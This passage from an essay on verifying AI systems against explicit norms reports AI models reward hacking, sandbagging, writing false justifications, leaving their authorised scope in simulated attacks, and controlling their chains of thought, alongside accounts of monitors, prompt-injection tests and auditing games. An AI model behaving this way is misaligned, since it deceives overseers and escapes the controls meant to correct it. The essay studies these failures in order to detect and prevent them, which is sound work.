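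The effect may depend on what kind of test the model thinks it is taking, which a single figure for awareness can't show. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) found that Qwen3-32B complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it treated a request in its written reasoning as a test of its ability to follow instructions than when it treated the request as a test of its boundaries.

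Artificial tests can also make a system look worse than it is. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) cites a study of Google's Gemini agents in which more realistic settings and fewer nudges to misbehave cut measured sabotage almost to zero. An auditor therefore can't simply mark down a model's score because it recognises her tests. A larger sample doesn't solve the problem either, because it only gives a more precise estimate of how the model behaves under test conditions.

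In September 2026, OpenAI added a caution about its alignment tests to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for its newest model. According to the added text, observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings, and readers should consider that result alongside the findings on evaluation awareness.

### What the requirements leave out

Even if the bank could prove that every future decision will meet its requirements, some harms would not show up in the recorded inputs and outputs. Suppose the system approves a family's mortgage, but the bank takes four months to release the money and the seller finds another buyer. The log would still show a correct approval. If a clerk types in the wrong income, the system may meet the 30 per cent requirement for that figure and still refuse someone who qualifies. If a branch discourages certain people from applying,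 the system won't make any decisions about them.

A check can also miss harms caused by *proxies* among the recorded inputs. A proxy is information that stands in for other information, as a women's college did for sex in Amazon's résumé screener. Suppose the bank tries to ensure fairness by keeping ethnicity out of the system, but the system uses addresses, which the privacy requirement allows because the tax agency already has them. Suppose also that 1,000 applicants from each of two ethnic groups would have payments above 30 per cent of their income, so the bank is free to refuse them. Of these applicants, 100 from group A and 800 from group B live in the same district. If the system refuses everyone from that district and approves everyone else, it approves 90 per cent of group A and 20 per cent of group B without receiving anyone's ethnicity.

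Removing addresses might not help if employers and spending patterns together reveal much the same information. The bank could instead compare approval rates between the groups, but that requires knowing each applicant's ethnicity, which the bank has deliberately not collected. An outside auditor could hold this information separately and give the bank only the totals.

Some requirements also need judgement to check, such as a rule that the bank should explain refusals clearly. Developers increasingly give this work to AI graders. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a forum post, questions Anthropic's reliance on evaluators mostly from the tested model's own family, because their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. The post claims only that some of the verdicts are too confident, not that the model is unsafe. OpenAI's forecasts raise a similar concern, since a GPT-5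 model graded other GPT-5 models both before and after release. If the grader consistently missed something, the forecast and the outcome would still match.

Even when a system meets a norm perfectly, the norm can also fail the value it serves. In the earlier comparison, the lender with equal approvals met its norm by lending to ten people in group B who couldn't repay. If they lose their homes, a check done at approval will miss it, and many people would hesitate to call the result fair to group B.

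### Systems trained to satisfy the norm

These gaps matter more when someone trains the system to pass the check. Suppose the bank trains its model to make as much profit as possible and penalises it for each recorded violation. The training will favour any profitable behaviour that the requirements don't cover, even if nobody at the bank intends it.

The 30 per cent norm has such a gap. Suppose an applicant earning $4,000 a month wants to borrow $200,000 over 30 years. At 5 per cent interest, she would pay about $1,074 a month, or 27 per cent of her income, so the bank must approve her. At 7 per cent, she would pay about $1,331, or 33 per cent, so the bank may refuse. A system that sets both the interest rate and the decision can therefore reject her without violating the norm by calculating her payments at 7 per cent. If the central bank's rate is 5 per cent, the higher rate also satisfies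 the cap of 2 points above it. The drafters could close this gap by fixing the interest rate used in the calculation, but the next round of training might produce a system that exploits another.

Calculator hacking is a similar, real example. Williams and colleagues classify it as reward hacking, which means earning a good score in training without doing what the score was supposed to measure. The model would pass a check that only counted how often it opened its browser.

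A pass is therefore better evidence if nobody trained the system on that check. OpenAI applies this idea in its tests of *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get a model to ignore its safety rules. In one set of tests, half of the prompts came from an attacking program that OpenAI had not used to produce training data. A bank can similarly keep its test cases secret. But the glass-box method requires the bank to make its norms explicit to stakeholders, so it can't hide the norms from the people who train the system.

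### How defenders of the method can reply

One reply is that the claim was relative to a context. If the bank and its stakeholders agree that certain norms count as fairness, then meeting those norms is fair in their context by definition. This is a good answer to someone who prefers another definition of fairness. It doesn't help with proxies or unchecked decisions, because agreeing on what fairness means can't establish how the system will treat future applicants. It also makes the "guarantee" less impressive, since part of it comes from the agreement.

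Defenders can also point out that the bank can revise its norms. Aler Tubella and colleagues list changes in systems, values and norms among the main challenges of the observation stage. If families lose houses because of slow payments, the bank can add a norm on delays, but someone has to notice the harm first. The log doesn't record that harm, so the bank will probably learn of it from complaints. The bank may also be unable to apply the new norm to old cases if it never recorded when it released the money.

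The strongest reply is that monitoring continues after the system goes into use. A monitor checks real decisions, so it avoids the problem of unrealistic tests and can detect new violations when the applicants change. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy think tank IAPS, also recommends stronger safeguards after release as part of the answer to models that recognise tests. How much this helps depends on whether the bank can undo the damage. It can refund a customer it overcharged last month, but it can't easily return a house that someone else has bought. *Governance by Glass-Box* therefore calls for ways to intervene in a system's operation and to compensate people for harm, which a monitor alone does not provide.

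A failed check also needs much less inference than a passed one. If the auditor finds that the system refused one applicant whose payments would take 25 per cent of her income, the system has broken the 30 per cent requirement, whatever it did in the other 2,999 cases. The bank may argue that the requirement was badly written or the data wrong, but it has to make that argument about a particular person's application.

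## Can the method be applied to language models and agents?

The bank's lending system can only approve or refuse, so the people who draft its requirements know every possible output in advance. Suppose the bank also introduces an assistant built on a large language model. It reads customers' emails, looks up their accounts, writes replies and makes payments. This assistant is an *agent*, meaning that the model chooses one action after another and carries them out by calling *tools*, programs that do things like send an email or transfer money.

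Both stages of the glass-box method are harder to apply to an agent. An agent's reply can contain any text, so nobody can list all the acceptable replies. Many norms also depend on what the text means. For example, countless sentences could break a rule against pressuring customers who have fallen behind on a loan, including very polite ones. The context can change during a task, as when a customer who asked about savings rates mentions that she has lost her job. An action may also have its main effect later, as when the agent emails a branch and a clerk acts on the message the next day.

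The norm "stay within the authorised scope" raises all these difficulties. It requires an agent to use only the accounts, files and computers its task covers, out of respect for other people's control over what is theirs. The bank could turn it into a requirement that every tool call names a target on a list that a manager approved before the task began. A program can check that quickly, but the list doesn't settle whether the assistant may write to an accountant whom the customer mentions in passing. And if a misleading email leads the clerk to open someone else's account, the assistant's tool calls will all look proper.

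### From a principle to a rule with exceptions

Research on SLEEC rules offers the most detailed account of how to write norms for agents. *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules* (Townsend, Paterson and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of a robot that helps a person get dressed at home.

Stakeholders begin with a principle, such as respect for the user's autonomy. They choose a *proxy* for it that the robot can act on, in this case following the user's instructions. They then match the proxy to what the robot can do, which includes recognising speech and moving the curtains. This gives a preliminary rule that the robot opens the curtains when the user tells it to.

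Next they look for ways the rule could harm someone. The user might be undressed, so they add an exception in which the robot keeps the curtains closed and explains why. But a refusal could badly upset the user, so they add an exception to the exception.

| User's state | What the robot does when told to open the curtains | Principle that decides |
|---|---|---|
| Dressed | Opens them | Autonomy |
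| Undressed and calm | Keeps them closed and explains | Privacy |
| Undressed and highly distressed | Opens them | Preventing harm |

The stakeholders could keep adding exceptions, for example by allowing open curtains at night when the lights are off. Townsend and colleagues accept that the process has no natural end, and they recommend stopping when further exceptions no longer improve the rule. They present the process as a proof of concept.

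A checker needs four facts to apply the finished rule: whether the user gave the instruction, whether the curtains opened, whether the user was undressed, and whether she was highly distressed. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2023) translates rules of this kind into classical logic, so that a program can work out from these facts what the robot must do. A log can record the first two facts. The robot has to judge the other two from cameras, and it detects distress with opaque machine-learning components that analyse speech and facial expressions. If these components mistake a distressed user for a calm one, the robot keeps the curtains closed and the log shows that it obeyed the rule.

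### Checking the rules before the agent runs

In *Policy Modeling and Reasoning in Sociotechnical Systems*, the report of a 2025 seminar, De Vos, Fornara and colleagues distinguish three questions about machine-readable policies. *Validation* is about whether a policy represents what stakeholders need, *verification* is about whether a system's design respects the policy, and *compliance* is about whether the system's actual behaviour does. The SLEEC tools are strongest on validation and verification.

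Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, illustrate such norms with a robot that looks after someone with mild impairments. One rule requires it to call emergency support within two minutes of a smoke alarm. Another requires it to call within four minutes of finding the user on the floor. If the user doesn't agree to the call, the robot must not make it within those four minutes.

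The two rules can conflict. If the user falls and refuses help, and the smoke alarm goes off a minute later, the first rule requires a call by the third minute and the second forbids one until the fourth. The SLEEC-TK toolkit finds such conflicts by comparing rules in pairs. Another tool, LEGOS-SLEEC, checks all the rules together and also looks for rules that block something the robot must be able to do. It finds that the rule about falls stops the robot from calling for help when the user is unconscious, because an unconscious person can't agree to the call.

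Calinescu and colleagues repair the rule by shortening the ban to one minute and applying it only if the user is responsive. This fixes both faults but also changes the balance between values. A conscious person who refuses help is now protected from an unwanted call for one minute instead of four. Software can find this conflict, but stakeholders have to decide how much weight to give the refusal.

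The repair can also be lost when the rule is implemented. Calinescu and colleagues describe a run-time safeguard for the new rule as blocking the call unless the user agrees or something more urgent happens, such as a smoke alarm. Taken literally, that would again leave an unconscious person without help. The description is probably just a loose summary, but a programmer who worked from it would reintroduce the fault.

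To verify the robot's design, engineers draw it in a precisely defined diagram language, and a program searches it for sequences of events that break a rule, so that the engineers can correct it. In the example, the robot finishes fetching ingredients before it responds to a fall, and five minutes pass before it calls. Nobody can draw a comparable diagram of how a large language model chooses its next action. The bank could therefore use these tools to find conflicts among the assistant's norms, but not to prove that the assistant will follow them.

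Stakeholders also need to understand what the tools find. *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (2025) notes that people without technical training struggle to read the sequences that expose a conflict, and uses a language model to explain those sequences. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025) reports that new features helped four stakeholders understand and resolve problems in four case studies. This is encouraging, but four people are too few to show how a larger, less willing group would cope.

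### When the context changes during a task

A counts-as statement holds in one context. An auditor of the lending system can fix that context before she starts, but the bank's assistant may pass through several in a single conversation. *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts* (Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues, 2021) puts a condition, called a *guard formula*, in front of each context-dependent part of an ethical code. The agent takes in facts about its situation, and a rule applies when its guard is true. For the bank, a guard might be "the customer has reported losing her income", followed by a rule against offering her more credit.

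Because the guards are explicit, Dennis and colleagues can use model checking to verify that every context respects the stakeholders' key values. In model checking, a program explores the states that a model of the agent can reach. This verification again requires engineers to have written down the agent's reasoning. With a language model, someone also has to decide whether "things are tight since March" makes the guard true.

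Several contexts can hold at once. McKinlay and colleagues let each context add or remove values and priorities, and a more specific context overrides a more general one. Their example is a garden sprinkler that normally puts a healthy garden ahead of saving water. Suppose its owner adds one context for droughts, which reverses the priority, and one for new seedlings, which keeps it. If she plants seedlings during a drought, the contexts conflict and neither is more specific, so the rule for combining them gives no answer and she has to write a third context for that case. Ten true-or-false conditions have 1,024 possible combinations, although most may need no special treatment.

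*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) applies explicit norms to an agent that learns by trial and error. In its design, π-NoCCHIO, the learning agent works under advisors that represent different stakeholders. The advisors exchange arguments about whether a norm applies in the current situation, and the agent learns from both their judgement and its success at the task. People can read the arguments, though not what the agent has learned. Alcaraz tests the design in simulated taxi environments.

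The thesis also identifies a problem it calls *norm avoidance*, in which an agent learns to game its norms. Some experiments let the agent bring about the condition that cancels a norm. For example, if training rewarded the dressing robot for every instruction it carried out, it could learn that upsetting an undressed user lets it open the curtains, and a check of the curtain rule would find nothing wrong. Similarly, an assistant that could add targets to its own list could target anything and still be within its authorised scope. The bank therefore has to specify who may approve an exception, and the assistant must not be able to give that approval itself.

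### Stopping an action before it happens

The most direct way to apply norms to a language-model agent is to check each action just before the agent takes it. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) provides a language for writing such checks as rules, each with a trigger, a condition and a response. In the paper's example, the trigger is a money transfer, the condition is that the recipient is not a verified family member, and the response is to ask the user for confirmation. A rule for authorised scope could check before every action whether the target is on the approved list, and stop the agent if it is not.

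Wang and colleagues tested the language on three kinds of agent, first with rules they wrote themselves and then with rules written by OpenAI's o1 model.

| Agent | Test | Hand-written rules | Rules written by o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes and runs programs | 750 risky requests | Flagged 333 of 422 programs | Caught 87% of risky programs |
| Household robot | 250 risky tasks | Prevented every hazard | Caught 96% or 71% of hazards, depending on the reading |
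| Self-driving car | 8 scenarios that involve breaking traffic law | Complied in all 8 | Complied in 5 |

*AgentSpec* claims that the rules prevent over 90 per cent of unsafe program runs, but by its own counts they prevented 79 per cent of the programs that the agent tried to run. The figure rises to 91 per cent if two categories are excluded because Wang and colleagues found that the programs in them lacked the requested flaw. People who inspected the 333 flagged programs judged 58 harmless, so about one alarm in six was false. The result for the robot is ambiguous. The paper reports a "precision" of 95.56 per cent and a "recall" of 70.96 per cent. Precision normally means the share of alarms that were justified, and recall means the share of risky cases that the rules stopped, but the paper also describes the 95.56 per cent as the share of risky cases stopped.

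The rules also reduced the household robot's completion rate on safe tasks from 58.62 per cent to 54.26 per cent, a loss of about one in thirteen of the tasks it would otherwise have finished. Checking the conditions took less than 3 milliseconds on average, which is negligible compared with the agents' running times of about 10 to 25 seconds. If a rule requires confirmation from a person, the agent also has to wait for the reply.

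These results mostly measure protection against dangers that someone anticipated. Wang and colleagues wrote 25 rules for the program-writing agent, and the test contained the same 25 kinds of danger. Some of the rules that o1 drafted generalised badly. Several covered only the sensitive files named in the examples and missed similar ones, while another banned the robot from pouring any liquid, even on a houseplant.

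The robot's hand-written rule allows it to pour liquids only onto listed objects, so it refuses to pour onto any suitable object the drafters forgot. If they had listed forbidden objects instead, it would pour water onto any appliance they forgot. A list of permitted targets is safer for defining authorised scope, but the bank's staff will get more approval requests and may start granting them without checking them.

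### Rules about a sequence of actions

Looking up a customer's balance and sending an email are each harmless, but emailing the balance to a stranger is not. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) argues that a single tool call rarely breaks a rule, because the violation lies in how the steps combine. Like the relational norms in lending, such rules require the checker to keep a record of earlier steps.

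Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, write rules of this kind in a temporal logic, a formal language for stating which events must come before others. Their five general rules cover destructive actions, switching off protections, payments, sending data out, and changing the settings of a device. Each requires a matching approval earlier in the log. In the same form, the scope norm would be:

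for every target *t*: the agent acts on *t* → someone authorised *t* earlier

One test used recorded runs of OpenAI's GPT-4o rather than a live agent. The runs came from AgentDojo, a set of tests in which attackers plant instructions in material that an agent reads. The rules raised an alarm in 70.1 per cent of the 1,931 successful attacks and in 29.3 per cent of 123 harmless runs. In 52.4 per cent of the successful attacks, the alarm came in time to prevent the final harmful step.

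The rules did worst in banking, where they caught 97.4 per cent of successful attacks but also raised an alarm in 79.2 per cent of harmless runs, because honest customers make payments too. In travel, they caught only 16.5 per cent of successful attacks and raised an alarm in 11.1 per cent of harmless runs.

Kekatos and colleagues suggest using the general rules to select runs for human review, not to block actions. Even this review could be hard if attacks are rare. Suppose one run in a hundred contains a successful attack. At the overall rates, 10,000 runs would produce about 70 correct alarms and 2,900 false ones, so a reviewer would have to read about 42 flagged runs to find one attack.

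Most of the false alarms arose because the AgentDojo logs never record approvals, not because of a fault in the logic. The monitor therefore treated every payment as unapproved, and a simple list of risky actions would have given the same results. The bank would have the same problem with the scope norm if its log recorded what the assistant did but not what a manager had authorised. Kekatos and colleagues propose a standard record with twelve fields, and they report that rules discriminate better when the log includes where information such as a payee came from.

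Turning a log into events also introduced errors. The first version of their program recognised approvals partly by looking for the letters "ack", which also occur in the names of tools for the messaging service Slack. After they corrected this and a second error, the detection rate rose from 61.6 to 70.1 per cent. An auditor who read only the five rules would not have found either error.

Other projects build similar rules into running agents. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) checks the order of tool calls while the model is still generating them, so a forbidden call can be stopped before it is complete. *VIGIL* (2026) uses an automatic logic solver to judge the whole run and identify the call that broke a policy. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) extends the rules to groups of agents. This matters for authorised scope, because an agent that isn't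 allowed to open a file could otherwise ask another agent to read it.

### When the checker is a language model

None of these rules can detect whether an email puts unfair pressure on a customer. Kekatos and colleagues say their method cannot check norms about the meaning of free text. The common alternative is to ask another language model. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* describes two tools that do this. ShieldAgent derives logical rules from policy documents but lets a language model decide whether some of their conditions hold, while GuardAgent uses a separate model to evaluate an agent's actions. An option in AgentSpec goes further in one respect by letting the agent's own model decide what to do instead when a rule is broken.

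The glass box then contains an opaque part. Customers can read the rule "no message may reveal another customer's finances", but they can't tell how the checker will treat "your neighbour got a better rate". If the checker lets that message through, the log will show a pass.

The bank can still measure the checker's errors by comparing its verdicts with those of people. Suppose the assistant sends 10,000 messages, of which 100 reveal something they shouldn't. The checker catches 90 of these and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other 9,900, so it raises 189 alarms and more than half are false. If the bank knows both error rates, it can recover the true share of violations:

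(share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate) = (0.0189 − 0.01) ÷ (0.9 − 0.01) = 0.01

This gives the right total but doesn't identify the ten violations the checker missed. It also works only while the error rates stay the same. They may change when the bank updates either model, or when training teaches the assistant to use wording the checker misjudges. If both models come from the same developer, they may also fail in the same ways, as with the AI graders discussed earlier.

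The glass-box method suits the checker better than the assistant, because the checker only answers yes or no. An auditor could submit the same message with a different customer's name and require the same verdict. She could also test the checker on a secret set of messages that people have already judged. These tests give the bank evidence about the checker's verdicts that doesn't come from another model, though they don't show how the checker reached them.

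It also helps to minimise what the checker has to judge. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification* splits each clause of a policy into parts about place, time and the meaning of text, and checks each part separately. For example, the bank could require that customer data stays on its own computers, that the assistant gets approval before emailing anyone outside the bank, and that no message reveals another customer's finances. Ordinary programs can check the first two requirements, and only the third needs a judgement about meaning. The combined verdict includes a record of how it was reached, so an auditor can see whether a pass depended on that judgement.

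### Agents that left their authorised scope

Testers can most easily check whether a model stays within its authorised scope in a simulation, because they create the targets and know which ones the task covers. The UK's AI Security Institute ran such tests on a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, with OpenAI's filters against cyber misuse switched off. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the model, without being asked, completed an attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model.

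These percentages do not predict how often the models would do this in ordinary use, where the filters are on, the tasks are different and there is no simulation for a model to recognise. They may also understate how often the models broke the norm in the tests, because an agent that probed a forbidden target and then gave up would have left its scope without completing an attack.

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026). A developer can act on such a result without knowing what inside the model caused it.

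"Reliably" still needs a number before anyone can check it. If the bank's assistant handled 10,000 tasks a day and left its scope in 0.1 per cent of them, it would commit ten violations a day, and a single payment from the wrong account could do serious harm. For this norm, a rule that blocks a forbidden call is more useful than a monitor that counts violations afterwards. But the rule covers only what the call specifies. If the assistant has a tool that runs any program it writes, one permitted call could reach many targets not named in it. A tool that can only read the account of the customer in the current conversation is less useful, but the bank can know in advance which account it will access.

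## What does inspecting the internals add?

Suppose the bank's assistant tries to pay a bill from another customer's account, and a rule blocks the payment. The log shows which account the assistant tried to use, but not whether it misread a number, obeyed an instruction planted in an email, or has learned a habit that will reappear where no rule applies. Interpretability-based assurance (grounds for trust that come from examining a system's internal workings) is supposed to distinguish between such causes.

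The evidence can come from a model simple enough to read, an explanation fitted to a finished model, the internal state of a neural network, or the reasoning a language model writes before it answers.

### Models simple enough to read

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that decisions with serious consequences for people should use interpretable models, whose form is restricted so that people can follow how they work. Examples include a short list of rules and a points formula.

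Suppose the bank replaces its neural network with a scorecard. Every applicant starts with 100 points and loses 2 points for each per cent of her income that the payments would take. Applicants from one district lose a further 15 points. The bank approves anyone with more than 40 points left. If *s* is the percentage of income that the payments would take, an applicant from the district gets a loan only when:

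100 − 15 − 2*s* > 40, so *s* < 22.5

The scorecard therefore breaks the 30 per cent norm for everyone in the district whose payments would take at least 22.5 per cent of income but less than 30. That includes people who have never applied, whereas an auditor checking the log would find nothing until one of them did. However, the scorecard doesn't show who lives in the district, so the auditor still needs outside data to find out whether the deduction falls mainly on one ethnic group.

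Rudin argues that for structured data with meaningful features, such as income and age, simple models often perform about as well as complex ones, despite the common assumption that readable models are less accurate. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset. The team gained far more from interpreting the results, which exposed errors in the data that they could then correct.

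Her other main example is COMPAS, the tool that predicts reoffending. It needs more than 130 pieces of information, but a model with three rules about age and past crimes is equally accurate. Requiring more information also creates more chances for typing mistakes. If clerks mistype 1 per cent of entries, about 73 per cent of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error.

Rudin had not yet come across a high-stakes decision that required a black box. Her experience includes financial risk, so her argument applies directly to the bank's lending system. It doesn't help with the assistant that reads emails, because nobody can replace a language model with a decision tree. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, the proposal for a readable layer of probabilistic reasoning, makes this objection.

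### Explanations fitted afterwards

If the bank keeps its neural network, it can try to explain the decisions after the fact. One method is to run the network on many applications and fit a simple model to the results. Another is to change one applicant's details slightly and report the ones that affect the outcome as the reasons. Some methods also use the network's internals to calculate how sensitive the output is to each input. Many methods use only inputs and outputs, so they provide no evidence about the network's internals, although people often present them as an account of what happens inside.

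Rudin objects that such an explanation must sometimes be wrong. If it always matched the original model, the bank could use the explanation instead. An explanation that agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time misdescribes one decision in ten, and the applicant can't tell whether hers is one of those.

A rule that closely matches a system's decisions can still give the wrong reason for them. In the earlier proxy example, the system refused everyone from one district, which was home to 100 of the 1,000 applicants from group A and 800 of the 1,000 from group B. An analyst who knows each applicant's ethnicity could fit the rule "approve group A and refuse group B". That rule reproduces 1,700 of the 2,000 decisions, or 85 per cent, but the system never received anyone's ethnicity. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake when it fitted a model that included race to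 COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race.

Whether the mistake matters depends on the norm. If the bank promised equal approval rates, the fitted rule shows a real violation. But the rule is no evidence that the bank broke a promise not to use ethnicity as an input.

*Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* adds that these explanations are unstable, since a small change to an application can produce a very different explanation for the same decision. They are also approximations, so if an applicant disputes one, the bank can withdraw it without changing how it lends. Rudin suggests calling them "summaries of predictions". An auditor can use such a summary to decide which matched applications to submit next.

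### Reading a network's internal state

A neural network turns each input into long lists of numbers, called *activations*, one layer after another. Someone with access to the network can record these numbers and look for patterns. The simplest tool is a *linear probe*, which calculates a score:

score = w · h + b

Here h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. Researchers choose w and b using labelled examples, such as honest and deceptive answers, so that deceptive answers get high scores. Another tool, the *sparse autoencoder*, breaks activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers then try to work out what each feature represents. With *steering*, they change the activations and watch how the model's behaviour changes.

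Proponents claim that these tools can provide evidence that a fault is absent. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) give the example of a chatbot that might adapt its answers to please conservative or liberal users. Tests from outside can only accumulate examples in which the chatbot didn't pander. If no classifier could tell from its activations whether a user was conservative or liberal, that would be stronger evidence that it won't.

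This evidence is hard to get. A model that has just read "as a conservative, I think..." probably represents the writer's politics somewhere, and a classifier that finds no trace of them may be too weak. Finding the information doesn't show that the network uses it. In the district example, a probe could guess ethnicity correctly for 85 per cent of applicants from any network that stores addresses, even if its decisions don't depend on them. To find out whether the network uses the information, the auditor would have to alter the relevant activations and see whether decisions change.

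Another problem is that an inspection may cover only part of the system. Casper and colleagues cite thorough analyses of how networks perform simple tasks, but call extending them to larger systems an open challenge. An auditor who has identified a hundred features of the assistant still can't rule out a fault in the rest of it.

### Reasoning in plain language

A person or another model can also read a language model's written reasoning, or *chain of thought*, and look for plans to misbehave. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, call this a unique opportunity for AI safety. They also warn that it is imperfect and may be fragile, since developers could weaken it through choices they make for other reasons.

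Written reasoning can help where actions are ambiguous. For example, a model that does badly on a test may lack the ability or may be hiding it, which is called *sandbagging*. OpenAI notes in its system card for GPT-6 Astra that the two are hard to tell apart conclusively from actions alone. A sandbagging model's written reasoning, however, might contain the words "I should get this one wrong".

A model's written reasoning can omit what influenced its answer. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave models hints about the answers to test questions, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), a Brazilian news report. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. When the researchers rewarded models for following hints to wrong answers, the models often wrote false justifications.

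These figures may overstate the problem. Exame also describes work by Zaman and Srivastava, who found that a hint can influence the written steps without being mentioned in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the first test were faithful by other measures.

A plausible justification can also mislead whoever reads it. In a simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute, GPT-6.2 Astra checked records of violations by GPT-6 Astra. It missed 19 per cent of them when it saw only the actions and 51 per cent when it also saw the full reasoning. Exame reports that OpenAI's system card doesn't give the number of records or explain why the monitor did worse with the reasoning. Both models belong to the same family, so they may share blind spots. But in OpenAI's own tests of GPT-6 Astra, monitors that could read the reasoning generally did much better than those that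 saw only actions. So a developer can't assume that more evidence will improve a monitor's verdicts.

### The argument for inside access

In early 2024, outside auditors of the leading AI systems mostly had only black-box access. Casper and colleagues argued that this was not enough for a rigorous audit. They wanted auditors to have *white-box* access, which includes a model's weights and activations and the ability to train it further. They also called for *outside-the-box* access to information such as training data, documentation and the developer's own test results.

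They argue in part that a finite number of queries cannot guarantee anything about a black box without further assumptions. White-box access makes the search for faults more efficient, though it doesn't remove this problem for large networks. An auditor who can calculate how each small change to an input affects the output doesn't have to guess which change will cause a failure. Further training can also reveal abilities that a developer has suppressed but not removed.

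Auditors can use outside-the-box access to answer different questions. If the bank's auditor learns that the training data came from a period when one branch turned away self-employed people, she knows where to look for bias and can trace the fault to a decision someone at the bank made.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. It emphasises that auditors can apply the same test to very different systems, and describes the results as guaranteed to match how a system would behave in practice, which is too strong a claim for models that recognise tests. Still, a black-box test measures behaviour directly, whereas an auditor who finds a suspicious pattern in the activations must still infer how it will affect the system's behaviour.

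### Auditors against planted faults

Researchers have since tested auditors on models with deliberately planted faults. In an early test of this kind, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to exploit flaws in how it was scored and to conceal this objective, and human teams then investigated it. Three of the four teams found the objective, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench*. The test included no harmless models, so it didn't measure how often teams would accuse one by mistake.

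In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models: two that sandbagged, meaning they hid their abilities in some tests, and three harmless ones. Another team had to identify the sandbaggers. In the first phase, the investigators spent 160 working hours studying transcripts, trying different prompts and applying probes for deception. They caught one sandbagger, missed the other and wrongly accused all three harmless models.

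The probes did find signs of deception in a sandbagger, but they also responded to harmless quirks that the other team had built into the models. In the second phase, the investigators had another 80 hours and could train the models. They caught the sandbagger they had missed earlier, because its performance jumped after training on a single correct example. But harmless models sometimes improved too, and the final score was two out of five, slightly worse than tossing a coin for each model. Using such training to remove possible sandbagging worked better than trying to detect it, and Taylor and colleagues recommend this approach. With one investigating team and so few models, the game can't provide reliable error rates.

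*AuditBench* covers many more cases by replacing the human investigators with an AI agent. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to confess. The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. At the end of each investigation it made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour, and it succeeded if any of them was right.

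With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of investigations. The best tools were black-box ones in which a second model generated varied prompts. One of these had the models continue pieces of raw text instead of answering questions, and it raised the success rate to 58 per cent. Tools that used the models' internals helped with some models and did harm with others:

| How researchers planted the behaviour | Training against confession | Average effect of white-box tools |
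|---|---|---|
| Documents describing it | Weaker | Success rose from 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Examples of it | Weaker | Almost none |
| Documents describing it | Stronger | Success fell by 3.5 percentage points |
| Examples of it | Stronger | Success fell by 3.8 percentage points |

Sheshadri and colleagues found that the agent often had useful evidence but didn't reach the right answer. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that only reproduced the expected test results. The sparse autoencoder picked out features related to the format of such problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding. A better investigator might therefore get more from the same tools.

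In other cases the internal evidence gave the agent a lead. Some models were sceptical of AI regulation, but only when a conversation turned to specific legislation. The autoencoder's features pointed to AI governance, so the agent asked about AI policy until the bias appeared in the answers. In one group of these models, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 attempts by chatting and in 8 of 16 with the autoencoder. The best black-box tools found it in 15 of 16.

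These results support only part of the 2024 argument. Training a model was the most effective way to detect sandbagging, and it requires more than black-box access. But reading activations did not beat well-designed prompts in *AuditBench*. The best of those prompts require control over the exact text a model receives, including the markers that separate the user's words from the model's. A customer who chats with the bank's assistant doesn't have that control, so an auditor with only a customer's access would do worse than the reported 58 per cent.

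Planted faults may also be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues note that the narrow training used to plant a fault changes a small, readable part of a model, while a fault that emerges during ordinary training could be more spread out.

### When the reasoning becomes harder to monitor

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that current models were bad at following instructions about how to write their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. The paper described this as reassuring, because a model that can't control its reasoning on request probably can't disguise it from a monitor either.

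By September this reassurance no longer held for OpenAI's newest model. The GPT-6 Astra system card reports that, when the reasoning was between 750 and 1,250 tokens (words or parts of words) long, Astra followed such instructions in 60.9 per cent of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1 per cent and GPT-5.5 Thinking in 1.7 per cent. Astra could also do much harder tasks than earlier models without writing any reasoning, and in those cases a monitor can examine only its actions.

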